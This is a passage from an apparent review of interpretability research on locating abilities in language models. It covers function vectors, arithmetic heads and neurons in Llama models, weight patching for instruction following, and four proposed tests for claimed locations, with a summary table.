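Removing the head that helps mainly when there is little context makes the model worse at both positions but raises its in-context learning score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to raise this score. The proposed explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from context or by other means, so when a removal damages the other means, context can improve the predictions more. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a head is important at both positions but doesn't affect the difference between them.

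### Function vectors in other model families

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested how far such results generalise. They tried function vectors and a related method, task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals and translation. Task vectors replace a layer's whole internal state with the state from a prompt that contains examples. For function vectors, the researchers searched over the layer, the strength of the vector and the number of heads, from 2 to 1,024.

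The results varied greatly. Even after this search, several model families showed no improvement, and some models got worse. Da Silva and colleagues include function vectors in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct among their examples of unreliable behaviour, and blame the assumption that a few heads are responsible for the task in every model.

Heads can be important even when adding their function vector does not restore accuracy. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests, Pythia-2.8B was the only model in which adding the function vector did not recover most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the examples, but removing its function-vector heads still hurt performance more than removing its induction heads. The function vector is a sum of the heads' average outputs, which may be a poor substitute for what the heads do together on a real prompt.

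Part of the variation between studies can come from how they compute the measure. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which compares the final layer's token probabilities with an earlier layer's to make answers more factual. The original study had used the resulting scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, and reported that DoLa raised the first Llama 7B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64. With normalised probabilities, the score rose only to 0.52. On the same measure, DoLa lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 0.63 to 0.46.

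### Arithmetic

A few attention heads have unusually large effects on arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. Accuracy fell by 2% or less for 976 of the heads and by 10% or more for only three. The table gives the results for two of those three, named by layer and position.

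| Operation | Intact model | Without head 17.22 | Without head 14.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% |

To find the neurons that depend on such a head, Yu and Ananiadou scored every neuron by its log-probability increase, before and after removing the head. The head affects the answer through the neurons whose scores fall most. For "3+5=", the top neuron promotes "8" and "eight". Removing head 17.22 lowers its score from 0.82 to 0.13 and its activation from 6.21 to 0.95. The method combines a removal test, which finds the upstream cause, with a direct score, which finds where the answer enters the residual stream.

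On one-digit addition and subtraction, removing the top 99 neurons for each problem eliminated all correct answers. Keeping those 99 while removing all other feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy by only 3.9%. The second result shows where the model writes the answer but gives little evidence of where the model calculates it, because the method chose the neurons separately for each problem by how much they promote the answer. Keeping the neurons that promote "8" and removing their competitors naturally favours "8".

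Two other experiments compared fixed sets of neurons with random ones. In layers 0 to 15, Yu and Ananiadou selected 1,953 neurons whose outputs, after passing through attention layers, point towards at least two words for numbers or operations. Removing them lowered accuracy by 53.9%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.6%. In the second experiment, they kept only 5% of the neurons in layers 17 to 31 and fine-tuned the model. Its accuracy reached 82.3% with selected neurons and 17.1% with random ones.

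Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. They shortlisted neurons by attribution patching and re-ranked them by exact patching, using relative changes in probability. The overlap across the three formats was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced how strongly the model favoured the right answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

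They then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons therefore carry information that the failed run lacks, but the copied activations came from a run on the same numbers, so they may already have contained the finished answer.

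### Instruction following

Fine-tuning offers another way to locate an ability, because it leaves two models with the same architecture, one of which has the ability to a greater degree. *Weight Patching* runs both models on the same prompt and copies one component's weights from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. Since next-token probabilities are a poor measure of whether a long answer will follow an instruction, it first averages the difference between the tuned model's internal states with and without the instruction. This gives a direction in the residual stream. A component's score is

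(similarity with copied weights - base similarity) / (tuned similarity - base similarity)

where similarity is how closely the model's internal state matches that direction.

The study applied this to six kinds of instruction, such as using no commas or answering in capitals, in Llama-family models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It left out other instructions in the same dataset because their directions were too weak, so the results cover only the easier cases.

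Copying activations between the two models mainly selected heads in the middle layers, while copying weights selected more neurons in early layers. For the instruction to write in capitals, removing a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons scored well in both tests. According to the study, early neurons supply the instruction signal, and middle heads gather and route it. The choice between activations and weights mattered more than the choice between KL divergence and the similarity score, which gave similar patterns for later components.

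Exact scoring is slow for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, it took about 25 hours, compared with six seconds for a gradient estimate that found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons. In Llama-2-13B, the overlap was only 49%. The weight scores locate only what fine-tuning changed, so a component that instruction following depends on would score about zero if its weights were already suitable in the base model.

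### Tests for a claimed location

These experiments suggest four tests for a claim that certain parts are responsible for an ability.

Removing the parts of a model thought to produce an ability should hurt that ability more than removing the same number of random parts. The random parts should come from the same layers, because removal does more damage in some layers than in others. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing induction heads with removing the same number of random heads from each layer.

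Removing the parts should do little damage to other abilities. If it does a lot, the parts may be needed for language in general. Yu and Ananiadou's earlier experiment on knowledge heads is a good example to follow, since it measured the damage to both related and unrelated answers. The difference between token losses can't be used to measure this damage, because it stays the same when a removal makes every prediction equally worse.

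A search should select largely the same parts on a new sample, and those parts should still matter when the wording changes, though in circuits they often don't. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects function-vector heads using a score that doesn't require patching. Of the ten heads it picked, seven to ten were the same across different sets of prompts.

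If the parts thought to produce an ability do produce it, putting their activations or weights into a run that lacks the ability should restore it. The evidence is more convincing if the transplant can't contain the answer. A function vector meets that condition better than the arithmetic transplants because it is an average over prompts with many different answers.

In the table, "open" means that a study's main results do not settle the question.

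| Claimed location | Beyond random removal | Unrelated tasks spared | New prompts | Restored or transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important heads in OPT-66B (Bansal and colleagues) | open | open | partly | open |
| Function-vector heads (Todd and colleagues) | open | open | passed | passed |
| Function-vector heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | passed | open | passed | passed in most models |
| Induction heads, accuracy (Yin and Steinhardt) | failed above 1 billion parameters | open | open | open |
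| Arithmetic neurons (Yu and Ananiadou) | passed | open | partly | open |
| Arithmetic neurons (Naganna and colleagues) | passed | open | passed | passed |
| Instruction neurons (*Weight Patching*) | open | partly | open | passed |

Todd and colleagues pass the third test because their vectors also worked with 20 other prompt templates, raising GPT-J's average accuracy with shuffled examples from 32.3% to 76.2%. Bansal and colleagues' ranking transferred well to one new dataset, MathQA, but less well to another, LAMBADA. Yu and Ananiadou's partial pass is for the arithmetic heads that activate the neurons, because the most important head for each operation was the same for numbers of one, two and three digits.

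The evidence is weakest for the second test. *Weight Patching* partly passes it, since the neurons selected for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction. However, this result concerns restoration, and all the tasks involved following instructions. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but they don't repeat the test on their shared neurons. Yu and Ananiadou show that removing the division head hardly affects addition. This separates two kinds of arithmetic but doesn't show whether the head also contributes to tasks outside arithmetic.
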